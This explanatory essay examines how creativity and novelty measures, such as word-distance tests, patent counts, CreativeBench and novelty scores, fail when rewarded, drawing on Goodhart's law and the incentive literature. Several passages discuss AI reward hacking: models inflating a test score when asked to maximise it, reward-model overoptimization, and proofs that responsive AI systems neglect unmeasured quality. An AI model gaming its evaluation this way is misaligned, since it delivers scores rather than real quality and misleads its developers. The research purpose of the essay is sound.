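# How measures of creativity and innovation fail when they become targets

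## Turning creativity into a score

Nobody can observe creativity directly, so people who want to measure it use stand-ins. Psychologists use test scores, governments count patents, universities count citations, and AI developers collect ratings from people or from other AI systems. Once rewards depend on a stand-in, it tends to stop tracking the quality it was chosen to represent. This tendency is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

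The Divergent Association Task, which psychologists published in 2021, asks the test-taker to name ten nouns that differ from one another as much as possible. A program converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. The score is the average distance between the words (usually the first seven valid ones), multiplied by 100. No human has to rate the answers, which makes the task convenient for evaluating large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) tested a very simple program that picks words greedily to make the distances large. It scored 94.1, while people average 78.4 and language models 81.1.

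Language models can raise the score without such a program. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave models the usual instruction, then asked them instead to name ten words that maximise the test score. Most model families scored higher with the second instruction, though both instructions produced lists of unrelated nouns. When the test used a newer kind of embedding, no model family scored higher than nouns drawn at random from a dictionary.

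However, Schapiro and colleagues found that the score correlated with three rankings of language models' creative writing, one built from users' votes and two from grades by AI judges. The correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and all three stayed significant after the team adjusted for the models' general ability. But the score did not predict how varied a model's answers were. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the top scorer, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. The team also compared five models before and after training to follow instructions. Their average score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, while the number of different words across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97.

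The *goal* is the quality we care about, and a *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for it, here the distance score. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone attaches rewards, selection or training to it. Nakajima and colleagues did a mild version of this with a one-sentence instruction. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the proxy is pushed, through stronger rewards, more candidates to select from or more training. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not advance the goal. It need not break any rules. For example, the greedy program's nouns are valid answers to the question.

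### Four versions of the law

Several people arrived at the idea independently around the early 1970s. Jerome Ravetz, in his 1971 book *Scientific Knowledge and Its Social Problems*, discussed how, when a task's goals are complex and subtle, the skilled people who carry it out can pursue their own aims at its expense, though he did not state this as a law.

Goodhart's version came from monetary policy. Central banks had begun to set targets for money supply growth, relying on relationships that had held in past data. According to a first-person account reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), these relationships then broke down most severely for the measures that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart remarked, as a humorous aside, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control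 purposes".

Writing about social programmes, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more weight a quantitative indicator carries in social decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. His example was school tests, which may be good indicators under normal teaching. When scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose that value and the teaching suffers too. Campbell had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark, and formulations of his law go back to 1969.

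The popular wording came later, in a 1997 article on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had expressed the idea in similar terms a year earlier. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less well between students the more everyone expects to get one.

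These four claims differ in what counts as evidence for them. Ravetz described how skilled individuals behave. Goodhart described a statistical relationship, which can fail without any dishonesty because people adjust to a policy. Campbell added that the underlying activity is also harmed, and treated both harms as a matter of degree. If a subsidy for patents brings in worthless patents, patent counts become a worse guide to invention, which fits Goodhart's claim. If inventors also drop better projects to file those patents, invention itself suffers, which is the second harm Campbell described. Strathern's claim is the broadest and least exact of the four. It doesn't specify a mechanism or a degree, and taken literally it is false wherever a rewarded measure keeps part of its value. Later theorists have split Goodhart's law into four variants according to what causes the failure.

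### Novelty plus usefulness

Any score for creativity needs a definition of creativity. Most researchers define a creative work as one that is both original and effective, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition in a 2012 article. In *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, Simonton (2012) called this definition by far the most common and proposed adding surprise as a third criterion, modeled on patent law, which also requires that an invention not be obvious.

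Novelty is hard to measure because it depends on everything that came before a work. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. A schoolchild who rediscovers a theorem is creative only in the first sense. Any formula for novelty must therefore compare the work with some reference set, and the choice of set can decide the result. Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, describe a scoring system for mathematical answers in which the reference set can be a historical corpus or a snapshot of one classroom's answers. The same answer could be rare in the classroom but common in the corpus. If the reference set lacks a source, a copy of that source will look new.

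Usefulness poses a different problem because it can take decades to recognise. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists recognised their importance only around 1900. A committee scoring his paper after five years would have had almost no evidence of its usefulness. Funders and employers cannot wait that long, so they use early signs such as citations or a reviewer's guess. Usefulness also depends on who is judging and for what purpose. Kim and Runco, for instance, would let assessors give it more weight in applied research than in pure science.

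The common measures each capture part of this.

| Measure | How the number comes about | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Divergent-thinking tests | People list uses for a common object or complete unfinished drawings; raters score the answers | Whether the person goes on to make anything of worth |
| Semantic distance | A program averages the distances between embeddings of words or texts | Usefulness, and often sense |
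| Patent counts | An office or researcher adds up applications or grants | The value of each patent |
| Citations | A database counts later works that refer to this one | Why they refer to it, and worth that nobody has noticed yet |
| Review scores | Experts grade a paper or proposal, and someone averages the grades | Worth that shows only later |
| LLM judges | A large language model grades or compares works | Qualities that the model does not pick up |
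| Reward models | A model learns to predict people's preferences; its score then trains another model | Whatever the people rating could not see or did not value |

Some of these links are weak even before anyone tries to raise the scores. Schapiro and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which scores for listing unusual uses correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's creative achievements. Psychologists accept the word-distance test partly because it correlates with the unusual-uses test.

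Automatic scores for stories do even worse. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by language models. The Creativity Index, a formula designed to detect how derivative a text is, had a correlation of 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. An LLM judge gave every AI-written story 5 out of 5 for creativity, where people averaged 3.27, so its scores could not separate better AI stories from worse ones. Its ratings of the human-written stories varied, but had a weak rank correlation of 0.23 with people's. So even with no rewards involved, a proxy's reliability depends on which works it is scoring. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) likewise reports that creativity metrics for text give inconsistent results across and within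 three domains.

### Combining the two halves: CreativeBench

Once novelty and usefulness each have a score, the two have to be combined. Adding them is simplest, but a high score on one can then make up for a low score on the other. Kim and Runco's example is an aeroplane made of cinder blocks, which could score well on originality alone. If the scores are multiplied instead, a zero on either makes the total zero. A third option is to require a minimum of relevance and then rank by novelty. Nakajima and colleagues did this with a modified word test in which every noun must relate to a cue word. Their version follows the standard definition of creativity more closely than the original test does, but when Schapiro and colleagues checked it against seven benchmarks of creative work, it predicted none of them significantly. The original test did much better on creative writing.

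Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CreativeBench*, chose multiplication. CreativeBench is a set of 1,859 programming problems. Some require a model to combine ideas from different areas of programming, and others forbid the usual solution so that the model has to find another route. The score is

creativity = average of (quality × novelty) over a model's solutions.

Quality comes from running the program against tests. A single program passes or fails, so a quality between 0 and 1 makes sense only as a pass rate over several attempts. Novelty is the sum of two distances between the program and a baseline, such as the model's solution to the same problem without the restriction. One is the distance between embeddings of the two programs, which ranges from 0 to 2. The other is the share of four-character sequences that the programs do not have in common, which ranges from 0 to 1. Novelty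 can therefore range from 0 to 3, and so can the product of quality and novelty. In Boden's terms, the novelty score is closer to a measure of what is new for the model than of what is new in history.

Suppose one model's work passes 90% of the time and departs moderately from the baseline, with a novelty of 1.0. Its score is 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.90. Another model's work passes only 40% of the time but is very odd, with a novelty of 2.8. It scores higher, at 0.4 × 2.8 = 1.12. The veto doesn't prevent this, because it operates only near zero. Rescaling novelty to run from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent it either, because that shrinks both scores by the same factor.

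Kim and Runco recommend a weighted geometric mean, in which each half is raised to a power, its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights this is the square root of the product, so the odd work still scores higher. The sound work scores higher only if quality has more than about 56% of the weight. Choosing the weights means judging how much correctness is worth, and the standard definition doesn't specify them.

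The example is hypothetical and extreme. A novelty of 2.8 needs an embedding distance of at least 1.8, while different models' solutions to the same problem are on average only 0.08 apart. Wang and colleagues give detailed results for two models, whose novelty averaged about 1.5 to 1.7 on the combination problems and 0.5 to 0.7 on the others. A work with a pass rate of 0.4 needs a novelty above 2.25 to score above 0.90. So among the solutions that models normally produce, the formula would usually rank the sound work first.

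### Agreement before optimisation

Wang and colleagues also compared their automated ranking of a sample of solutions with a ranking by experts, and found a correlation of 0.78. The human evaluators they describe were three master's students in computer science, so "experts" overstates their expertise, but 0.78 is a good result for a creativity measure. It doesn't show that the score would be safe to use as a target.

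That does not follow, because a correlation describes a particular collection of works, and attaching rewards to a score changes which works get made. Suppose a second formula squares the pass rate before multiplying by novelty. If all the works in the sample have a novelty near 1.6, both formulas rank them almost entirely by pass rate and agree equally well with the experts. But the formulas rank the two works above in opposite orders, and the second gives the sound work 0.81 and the odd one 0.45. The experts' ranking cannot show which formula is right about the odd work, because the experts never saw anything like it. Optimising for a score favours whatever scores highest, which may well be such a work.

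Pressure also gives people and AI systems a reason to do things they otherwise wouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested how much cosmetic edits change the novelty measure. Renaming a variable shifted the character-sequence part by about 0.015, and doubling a program's length with comments shifted it by about 0.06. These shifts are small, but the average novelty of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, varied by only about 0.015 across prompting methods on the problems with forbidden solutions. Normalising the formula's components left the ranking of models almost unchanged. This suggests the ranking is robust for models that aren't trying to exploit the score, but it is much weaker evidence about models that are.

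None of this shows that the score would fail if models were optimized for it. Wang and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a method that repeatedly rewrites a model's prompt and keeps promising versions, and Qwen2.5-7B's creativity score on the combination problems rose from 0.168 to 0.175. Its pass rate rose from 9.2% to 10.8% while average novelty fell from 1.56 to 1.53, so the gain seems to have come from more working programs rather than more novel ones. It probably helps that half of the score depends on passing tests. But rewriting prompts is a mild form of optimization, and the team did not train any model on the score. A stronger test would be to train a model on it, then ask people to rank the new top-scoring programs and see how much of the 0.78 remains.

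## Theory: how a score and its goal come apart

A hypothetical foundation receives 10,000 research papers and gives prizes to the ten with the highest novelty scores. A formula calculates each score from how much the paper's text differs from the text of earlier papers. The foundation wants to reward valuable contributions, and it trusts the formula because higher-scoring papers were usually better in a sample that experts had assessed. The prize turns the score into a target, and the ten winners may then be less valuable than the foundation expected, for several different reasons.

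### Four kinds of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of Goodhart failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their remedies differ, so a foundation unhappy with its winners needs to know which kind it has.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. A paper's score depends partly on its worth and partly on luck, such as which earlier papers happen to be in the database. The top-scoring papers tend to be both good and lucky, so on average they are worse than their scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this. The problem is mild, because a higher score still means a better paper on average. The foundation should still give the prizes to the top ten, but expect less of them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends a Bayesian correction, which here means shrinking each estimate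 towards the average, and shrinking it more the noisier the score is.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when the relationship between score and worth changes at the extremes. Papers very close to earlier work often add little, so among ordinary papers distance from earlier work is a decent sign of worth. But some texts are far from everything because they make no sense. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this failure can happen. The formula may be a rough approximation that fits ordinary papers but not more distant ones, or the underlying relationship may change at some point. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The foundation can correct a rough approximation by assessing more of the distant papers. If it can't do that, it can select less strictly, for example by drawing the ten winners at random from the top hundred. *Embedded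 Agency* warns that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change can be sharp.

*Causal Goodhart* results from the foundation's own actions. Suppose it notices that good papers often borrow terms from distant fields, and it runs workshops that teach applicants to do the same. The borrowed terms and the good ideas had both come from wide reading, so the workshops raise the scores without improving the ideas, even though nobody has cheated. The foundation could test for this in advance by offering the workshop to a randomly chosen half of the applicants and asking experts to compare the two groups' papers without seeing the scores. The problem doesn't arise if the foundation only chooses among papers that people have already written.

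In *adversarial Goodhart*, a measure fails because other people act on their own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect", named after a bounty on dead cobras that British authorities in India supposedly offered, which led people to breed cobras. The prize similarly gives entrants a reason to swap ordinary words for rare ones, or to take an idea from a source outside the database. Others may also exploit the foundation's choices, as when a software company that wants publicity sponsors papers that are likely to score well for irrelevant reasons. No general remedy exists. The foundation can keep the formula secret, check the winners by hand or make manipulation harder, but each of these has drawbacks.

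These categories overlap. An entrant who fills a paper with invented jargon is acting adversarially. The jargon also raises the score without changing the paper's worth, as in the causal case, and puts the paper among texts that no expert has assessed, as in the extremal case. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treats causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. Its example is a reward model that learns to favour long answers because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by the model's score then yields longer answers that are no better, which looks much like noise in the data.

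*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post, objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad and that regressional Goodhart doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection seems right to the extent that Goodhart described regularities that collapse when used for policy, while in regressional Goodhart, noise spoils even the first selection, whether or not anyone reacts to it. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match the original formulations. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, by Mateusz, instead sorts the causes in the three ways its title lists.

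The four names are still useful because the failures appear at different scores and times. Noise affects every score level from the first round of prizes. An extremal failure appears only among the highest scores. A causal failure appears when the foundation changes something, and an adversarial failure tends to grow as entrants learn how the formula works.

### A noisy score and a rare exploit

A small model shows how much these differences matter. Write the score as

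M = G + error,

where M is the score and G is the goal. Let G follow a standard normal distribution, so that the average paper has a worth of 0 and about one paper in 44 exceeds 2. Let the error also be normal, with an average of 0 and a variance of s², and let it be independent of G. The expected worth of a paper with score m is then

m / (1 + s²).

This happens because worth contributes only 1 of the scores' total variance of 1 + s². On average, worth makes up the same share of any high score. With s² = 1, that share is one half, so a paper that scores 4 has an expected worth of 2. The foundation will be disappointed if it expected 4, but selection has still helped a great deal, since a paper picked at random has an expected worth of 0.

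Real novelty ratings may be noisier than this. *Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) examined expert ratings of 98 research ideas and found a correlation of about 0.37 between pairs of experts. If each rating is true novelty plus an independent error, that correlation implies an s² of about 1.7, and a rating of 4 from a single expert implies an expected novelty of only 1.5. Experts may also share biases, which this calculation would count as true novelty.

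Under the noise model, an automatic score could have a correlation with expert ratings above 0.37, which the paper concludes is close to the practical upper limit. The paper reasons that a program can't be expected to agree with an expert more than experts agree with each other. But a perfect measure of novelty would have no error of its own, so its correlation with one expert would be the square root of 0.37, or about 0.61, and its correlation with an average of several experts would be higher.

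A score with no noise can still fail if it has one weakness. Suppose M equals G for nearly all papers, but about one paper in a thousand contains an exploit, such as invented terminology, that adds ten points to M. Among 10,000 papers, about ten have the exploit. They score around 10, while the best paper without it scores about 3.9, so they win all ten prizes. The exploit is unrelated to worth, so the winners' average G is near 0, the same as in a lottery. Ranking by G would have picked ten papers with an average G of about 3.4.

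The damage depends on how strictly the foundation selects. This table gives the average worth of the winners for prizes of different sizes.

| Winners out of 10,000 | Exact score | Noisy score (s² = 1) | Exact score, but ten papers have the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | about 0 |

Stricter selection keeps helping with the noisy score, but with the exploit it helps only until the foundation cuts the number of winners from a hundred to ten, which erases the whole gain. Drawing ten winners at random from the top hundred would avoid most of the loss, because their average worth would be 2.4.

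An ordinary validation study would favour the wrong score, because across all 10,000 papers the exploitable score has a correlation of 0.95 with worth, compared with 0.71 for the noisy score. If the foundation had checked 200 papers at random, there would have been an 82% chance that none contained the exploit, and the exploitable score would then have looked perfect.

Mathematical work on AI agents shows a similar pattern. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising a proxy than by ignoring it, unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the goal. It also proves that when the agent's capabilities are limited, maximising some proxies improves on the status quo, a result it calls "Goldilocks' Law".

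### Why extreme errors matter most

The exploit does so much harm because it makes a huge error much more likely than a huge achievement. Statisticians say a distribution has a light tail if extreme values quickly become almost impossible, as in the normal distribution. It has a heavy tail if they stay fairly likely, as in a power law, where doubling the size of an event always divides its probability by roughly the same factor. A very high score must come from great worth, a huge error or both. If errors have the heavier tail, a huge error is the more likely explanation.

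El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) worked this out for several distributions in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They model the score M as the goal G plus an error, and in most of their theorems they assume that the error is independent of the goal. They then study what happens as selection keeps a smaller and smaller share of the candidates.

If candidates' worth (the goal) and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed, the correlation between score and worth among those selected falls to zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. If worth has an upper limit and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected worth of the winners levels off, which has been called a weak Goodhart's law. If the errors instead follow a power law, the winners' expected worth first rises and then falls, which has been called a strong Goodhart's law. It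 falls back to the average of all candidates but no lower, so the strictest selection is worse than moderate selection but no worse than choosing at random.

They also offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors. If ρ is the correlation between score and goal, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, the smallest safe share would be the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be far too cautious outside the cases it comes from. In the exploit example, it would keep the foundation from selecting less than the top 32%, although choosing the top 1% works well there.

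When both worth and error follow power laws, the effect of stronger selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If worth has a sufficiently heavier tail, the correlation between score and worth among the top candidates approaches 1, and stronger selection makes the score a better guide. If error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, though this may require extremely strong selection. In one computed example, the harm began only when selection kept about one candidate in four million.

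Winners can be worse than those a lottery would pick if large scoring errors tend to fall on bad candidates. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the winners' expected worth falls without limit, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of worth. This is a plausible worry for prizes, because entrants with weak papers have the most to gain from exploiting the score.

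Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and studied two cases. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal with covariance c, and the goal has the larger variance. If the goal's variance is 1, the expected worth of candidates above a high threshold m is roughly

m(1 + c) / (1 + s² + 2c).

With c = 0 this is the simple formula again. The variance condition guarantees that score and goal correlate positively to begin with. As the threshold rises, the winners' worth keeps rising, but the correlation between score and worth among them shrinks to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign". It could easily mislead a foundation that studied only its winners, because the score would barely predict which of them was best, even though it had worked well for picking them from the 10,000.

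In the second case, worth follows an exponential distribution, the errors have a heavy tail, and the least worthy candidates get the largest errors. The winners' expected worth then falls to the lowest possible value, and it falls faster when the errors' tail is lighter. The outcome therefore depends on both how heavy the tail is and which candidates get the large errors.

These theorems leave gaps. Majka and El-Mhamdi's heavy-tailed case is a single constructed example, and they have no results for dependent errors when worth has a heavy tail. Most of the results also describe a limit that no real prize reaches. The error in the exploit example is light-tailed because it can never exceed ten points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with independent, light-tailed errors and no upper limit on worth, expected worth eventually rises without bound. The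 example agrees with this. With a million entries, a thousand would have the exploit, and the top ten would be the best of that thousand, with an average worth of about 2.7. But with 10,000 entries, the foundation still gets ten worthless winners. Kwa and colleagues allow for this by treating an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it can get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

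None of this work measures the errors of a creativity score. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for chatbots, and the models' scores looked mostly light-tailed. Random samples can easily miss a rare exploit, so the team also searched directly for texts with unusually high scores, which yielded only small gains. Other researchers have found that when training optimizes heavily for a reward model's score, the true quality of the output can start to fall.

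### Moving effort to the measured task

The example so far assumes that the papers existed before the foundation chose among them, but a reward also changes how people spend their time. The standard model of this comes from economics. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks and can measure only some of them. Like Campbell, Holmstrom and Milgrom use school tests as their main illustration. Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' scores feared that teachers would drill the basic skills tested instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

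In their model, workers choose how much effort to put into each task. They dislike effort only beyond a certain amount, so they will put in that amount for a fixed wage. They don't mind how they divide that effort between tasks, so they follow the employer's wishes. A bonus on one task gives them a reason to prefer it.

Suppose a researcher is happy to work 40 hours a week on a fixed salary. The employer wants both novel ideas and careful testing, and the value of the work is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives √(20 × 20) = 20. Now the employer adds a small bonus for the novelty score, which depends only on the hours spent on novelty. An hour of novelty work now earns more than an hour of testing, so the researcher stops testing and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove more generally that if the unmeasured task is essential and effort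 can move freely between tasks, the best linear contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even if the worker doesn't mind financial risk, although aversion to risk is the usual reason economists give for weak incentives.

The result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. When they don't, a bonus is optimal in the model, and its size depends on how the tasks interact. Suppose an extra unit of effort on either task is worth 1 to the employer, and the measurement is exact. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best bonus is 1 per unit of measured effort. If an hour on novelty adds half as much to the burden of further testing as an hour of testing does, the best bonus is 0.5. If it reduces that burden by the same amount, the best bonus is 1.5. The last case could apply to a researcher who has to read widely to find something new and designs better tests as a result.

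Holmstrom and Milgrom point to business patterns that fit their model, such as pay at fast-food outlets. Franchisees, who own their outlets, keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned outlets usually get no explicit incentive pay. According to the model, strong short-term incentives would lead these managers to neglect the long-term value of an outlet they do not own. This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't show how far creative workers' tasks compete for their attention, which will vary from job to job.

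Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the same reasoning to AI systems. They prove that if an evaluation covers only some dimensions of quality, an AI system that responds to it will put too little effort into the others. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of such systems and that no fix to the reward model will remove it. Their proof assumes that total effort is fixed and that effort on one dimension never improves another, so it leaves out the case in which Holmstrom and Milgrom found that strong rewards help.

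We also can't tell from the proof how large the loss will be. Suppose quality has two equally important dimensions with diminishing returns, so that quality on each is the square root of the effort it gets, and the evaluation covers only one of them. If the system's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on the developer's real goal, the unmeasured dimension gets 20% of the effort instead of 50%, but total quality falls by only 5%. If the evaluation's weight is 90%, the unmeasured dimension gets 1% of the effort and total quality falls by 23%. In this model, some distortion is inevitable, but the loss of quality depends mostly on the evaluation's weight.

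### Gaming that nobody intends

A measure can fail even when nobody responds to incentives. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) simulated a community of 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats or plans a strategy. The laboratories test hypotheses, 10% of which are true, and publish their positive results. Laboratories that put more effort into avoiding false positives, which are positive results for false hypotheses, get fewer of them but also complete fewer studies.

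At each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten and copies the one with the most credit for publications. The new laboratory uses the same methods as the original, sometimes with a small random change. The copying represents students who set up their own laboratories and researchers who imitate successful colleagues. Each simulation ran for a million steps, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

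Effort collapsed because, under the model's equations, a laboratory produces far more at low effort. Every laboratory detects 80% of the true hypotheses it tests. At the starting level of effort, it also gets positive results for 5% of false hypotheses and begins a study on about 63% of steps. At the lowest effort, it gets positive results for 67% of false hypotheses and begins a study on every step. Its output is then almost nine times as large, and the share of its published findings that are false rises from 36% to 88%.

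A careless laboratory in this model also publishes about 60% more true findings than a careful one, because it tests more hypotheses. But it publishes 21 times as many false ones, and readers can't tell which are which. Someone who counted only the true findings would therefore still conclude that counting publications had worked. The literature would be less reliable, but the count doesn't measure that.

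Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories repeat published studies. A repetition earned half as much credit as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to hold up lost a hundred times the credit it had gained. Effort still eventually fell to its lowest level because some careless laboratories were never caught, though it fell more slowly when half of all studies were repetitions.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the simulation from its written description. Four of the five sets of results matched the original. The fifth differed because an error in the original program made laboratories always repeat studies at the starting rate, even after their own rate had changed. In the corrected simulation, repeating studies gave laboratories such an advantage that nearly every study was a repetition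 after about 730,000 steps. Effort fell during this period because careless repetitions brought the greatest advantage, and eventually careless new research took over. The main conclusion still held, and Smaldino and McElreath published a correction.

The simulation shows that selection alone can spread bad methods, but not that this has happened. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. For small effects in the social and behavioural sciences, power averaged only 24%, with no improvement between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated appeals for larger studies. This fits their view that appeals don't work against incentives. But power stayed flat, whereas effort in the simulation falls to its minimum, so the data are also compatible with research that was weak all along.

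The result weakens one remedy for the novelty prize, which is to keep the foundation's formula secret. Secrecy makes deliberate gaming harder, but some research groups may still happen to write in unusual vocabulary. Those groups will win more prizes, hire more students and attract imitators, so the vocabulary will spread even though nobody knows why it works.

### Is creativity especially exposed?

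All of this applies to any measure, but novelty scores are arguably at particular risk. Researchers can validate a score only on existing works, and a novelty score rewards being different from them. The harder people optimize for the score, the less their work resembles the works used to validate it, and the less evidence there is that the score is still meaningful.

A measure can still work outside the familiar region, just as a stopwatch works for a world-record run. So the argument also requires that distance mean something different far from existing work. This is plausible for novelty, because both a breakthrough and nonsense can be far from everything before them.

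Tests of existing novelty scores support part of the argument. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) tested ten systems by changing the earlier papers that each system compared a paper with. One simple system scores a paper by the distance between its embedding and that of its nearest neighbour. Adding an exact copy of the paper to the comparison set lowered its score, as it should, in essentially every case, and adding a paraphrased copy lowered it in 99% of cases. But when Liu and Zhai reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and scattered them across other papers, the score fell in only 66% of cases, where chance would give 50%. An entrant who assembled a paper from reworded claims in many sources would have a good chance of passing it off as new.

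Liu and Zhai also collected 197 real cases in which a reviewer for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had disputed a paper's novelty by naming earlier work. Adding that earlier work to the comparison set lowered the nearest-neighbour score in only a quarter of the cases. In the rest, the score didn't change because another paper in the set was already closer.

The usual validation methods can miss such problems. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) describes comparing a new measure with expert judgements, or checking whether it agrees with older measures or predicts citations. Agreement with an older measure proves little if both have the same flaws. Expert ratings are also an imperfect check, because experts tend to rate good papers as novel. Liu and Zhai tested a system in which a language model rates a paper after retrieving related ones, and found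 a correlation of 0.69 with ICLR reviewers' ratings of technical novelty. When they replaced the summaries of the related papers with those retrieved for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68. Among accepted papers alone, the correlation disappeared. The system's ratings were apparently based on the paper's general quality, as judged from its title and abstract. If its score became a target, it would reward a well-written abstract whether or not the idea was new.

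Signals of novelty that are easy to produce do seem to become more common under pressure. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study of medical abstracts in which words such as "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" became at least 25 times more common between 1974 and 2014. They reasonably doubt that scientists had become that much more innovative. Fashions in writing may explain some of the increase, but adding these words also takes no effort.

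Novelty scores can still work well on the kind of material that people actually produce. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) found that its score was higher for papers that experts had given novelty-related tags, and under its strictest definition the difference was significant for every tag. These were published papers, so someone had already filtered out most of the nonsense. A foundation that applied the score only to peer-reviewed papers would be using it on material much more like the papers it was tested on. Better tools can also fix particular weaknesses. Liu and Zhai tested OpenNovelty, which uses a language model to check a paper's contributions against earlier work and cite its evidence. It caught 76% to 78% of the scattered, reworded claims and raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered papers, although nobody in that test was trying to fool it.

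A second reply is that some proxies are hard to fake. In the exploit example, suppose the trick took months of work, so nine of the ten entrants who used it gave it up. One worthless paper would still win, but the average worth of the ten winners would be about 3.1, close to the 3.4 of honest scoring. A measure can therefore be useful even if it can be gamed, as long as gaming it is so hard that few entrants do it. A program that passes hidden tests is harder to fake than unusual vocabulary, provided the tests cover what matters.

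With other proxies, efforts to raise the score also advance the goal. If the foundation required entrants to find the closest earlier work and explain how theirs differs, some would do it only for the prize, but they would still learn something useful about their field. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, strong rewards are a good idea when work on one task helps with another in this way.

Creative work may also suit hard selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results favour it when worth has a heavier tail than error, and a few discoveries do seem to matter far more than the rest. It's hard to be sure, because the evidence for this often comes from citations and other proxies, which have extreme errors of their own. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a proxy needs to be validated under the selection pressure it will face, though it notes that not every proxy becomes harmful.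 For the novelty prize, this would mean running a trial round with real money and asking experts to judge the top ten without seeing their scores.

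## Laboratory experiments on paying people for creative work

Researchers in accounting and economics have run small experiments on paying people for creative work. They randomly assign volunteers to different pay rules and ask them to make something creative, usually in under an hour. Judges who don't know which rule applied then rate the results. Because assignment is random, a difference between groups reflects the pay rule or chance, not the kind of person each contract attracts. A judge's rating is still a proxy for creativity, but a closer one than a patent count.

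### Rebus puzzles

Several of these experiments use rebus puzzles, in which words or pictures stand for a familiar phrase. For example, "funny" written twice above "words" written four times means "too funny for words". Participants invent puzzles instead of solving them, so both the number and the creativity of their puzzles can vary.

In *Measuring and Motivating Quantity, Creativity, or Both*, Kachelmeier, Reichert and Williamson (2008) paid one group for the number of puzzles they made, another for the puzzles' rated creativity, and a third for the product of the two, a creativity-weighted score. A fourth group received fixed pay. The group paid for quantity achieved a higher creativity-weighted score than the group paid for that score.

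That result is weaker evidence about creativity than it seems, because the score rewards volume. Ten puzzles rated 3 are worth 30 points, more than the 24 points for four puzzles rated 6. When the team instead counted highly creative puzzles, meaning those in the top quarter of the ratings, no pay scheme did better than the others, including fixed pay. Kachelmeier, Wang and Williamson (2014), in *The Role of Incentives in Sustaining High-Creativity Production Over Time*, call this a "dead heat". People on creativity-weighted pay made fewer puzzles overall, apparently because they held back weak ones, but they didn't produce more good ones. The headline of *Need Creativity?* (2012), an article in the alumni magazine *The Alcalde*, included the advice to push quantity over quality, which the 2008 experiment supports only for someone who wants a high weighted total.

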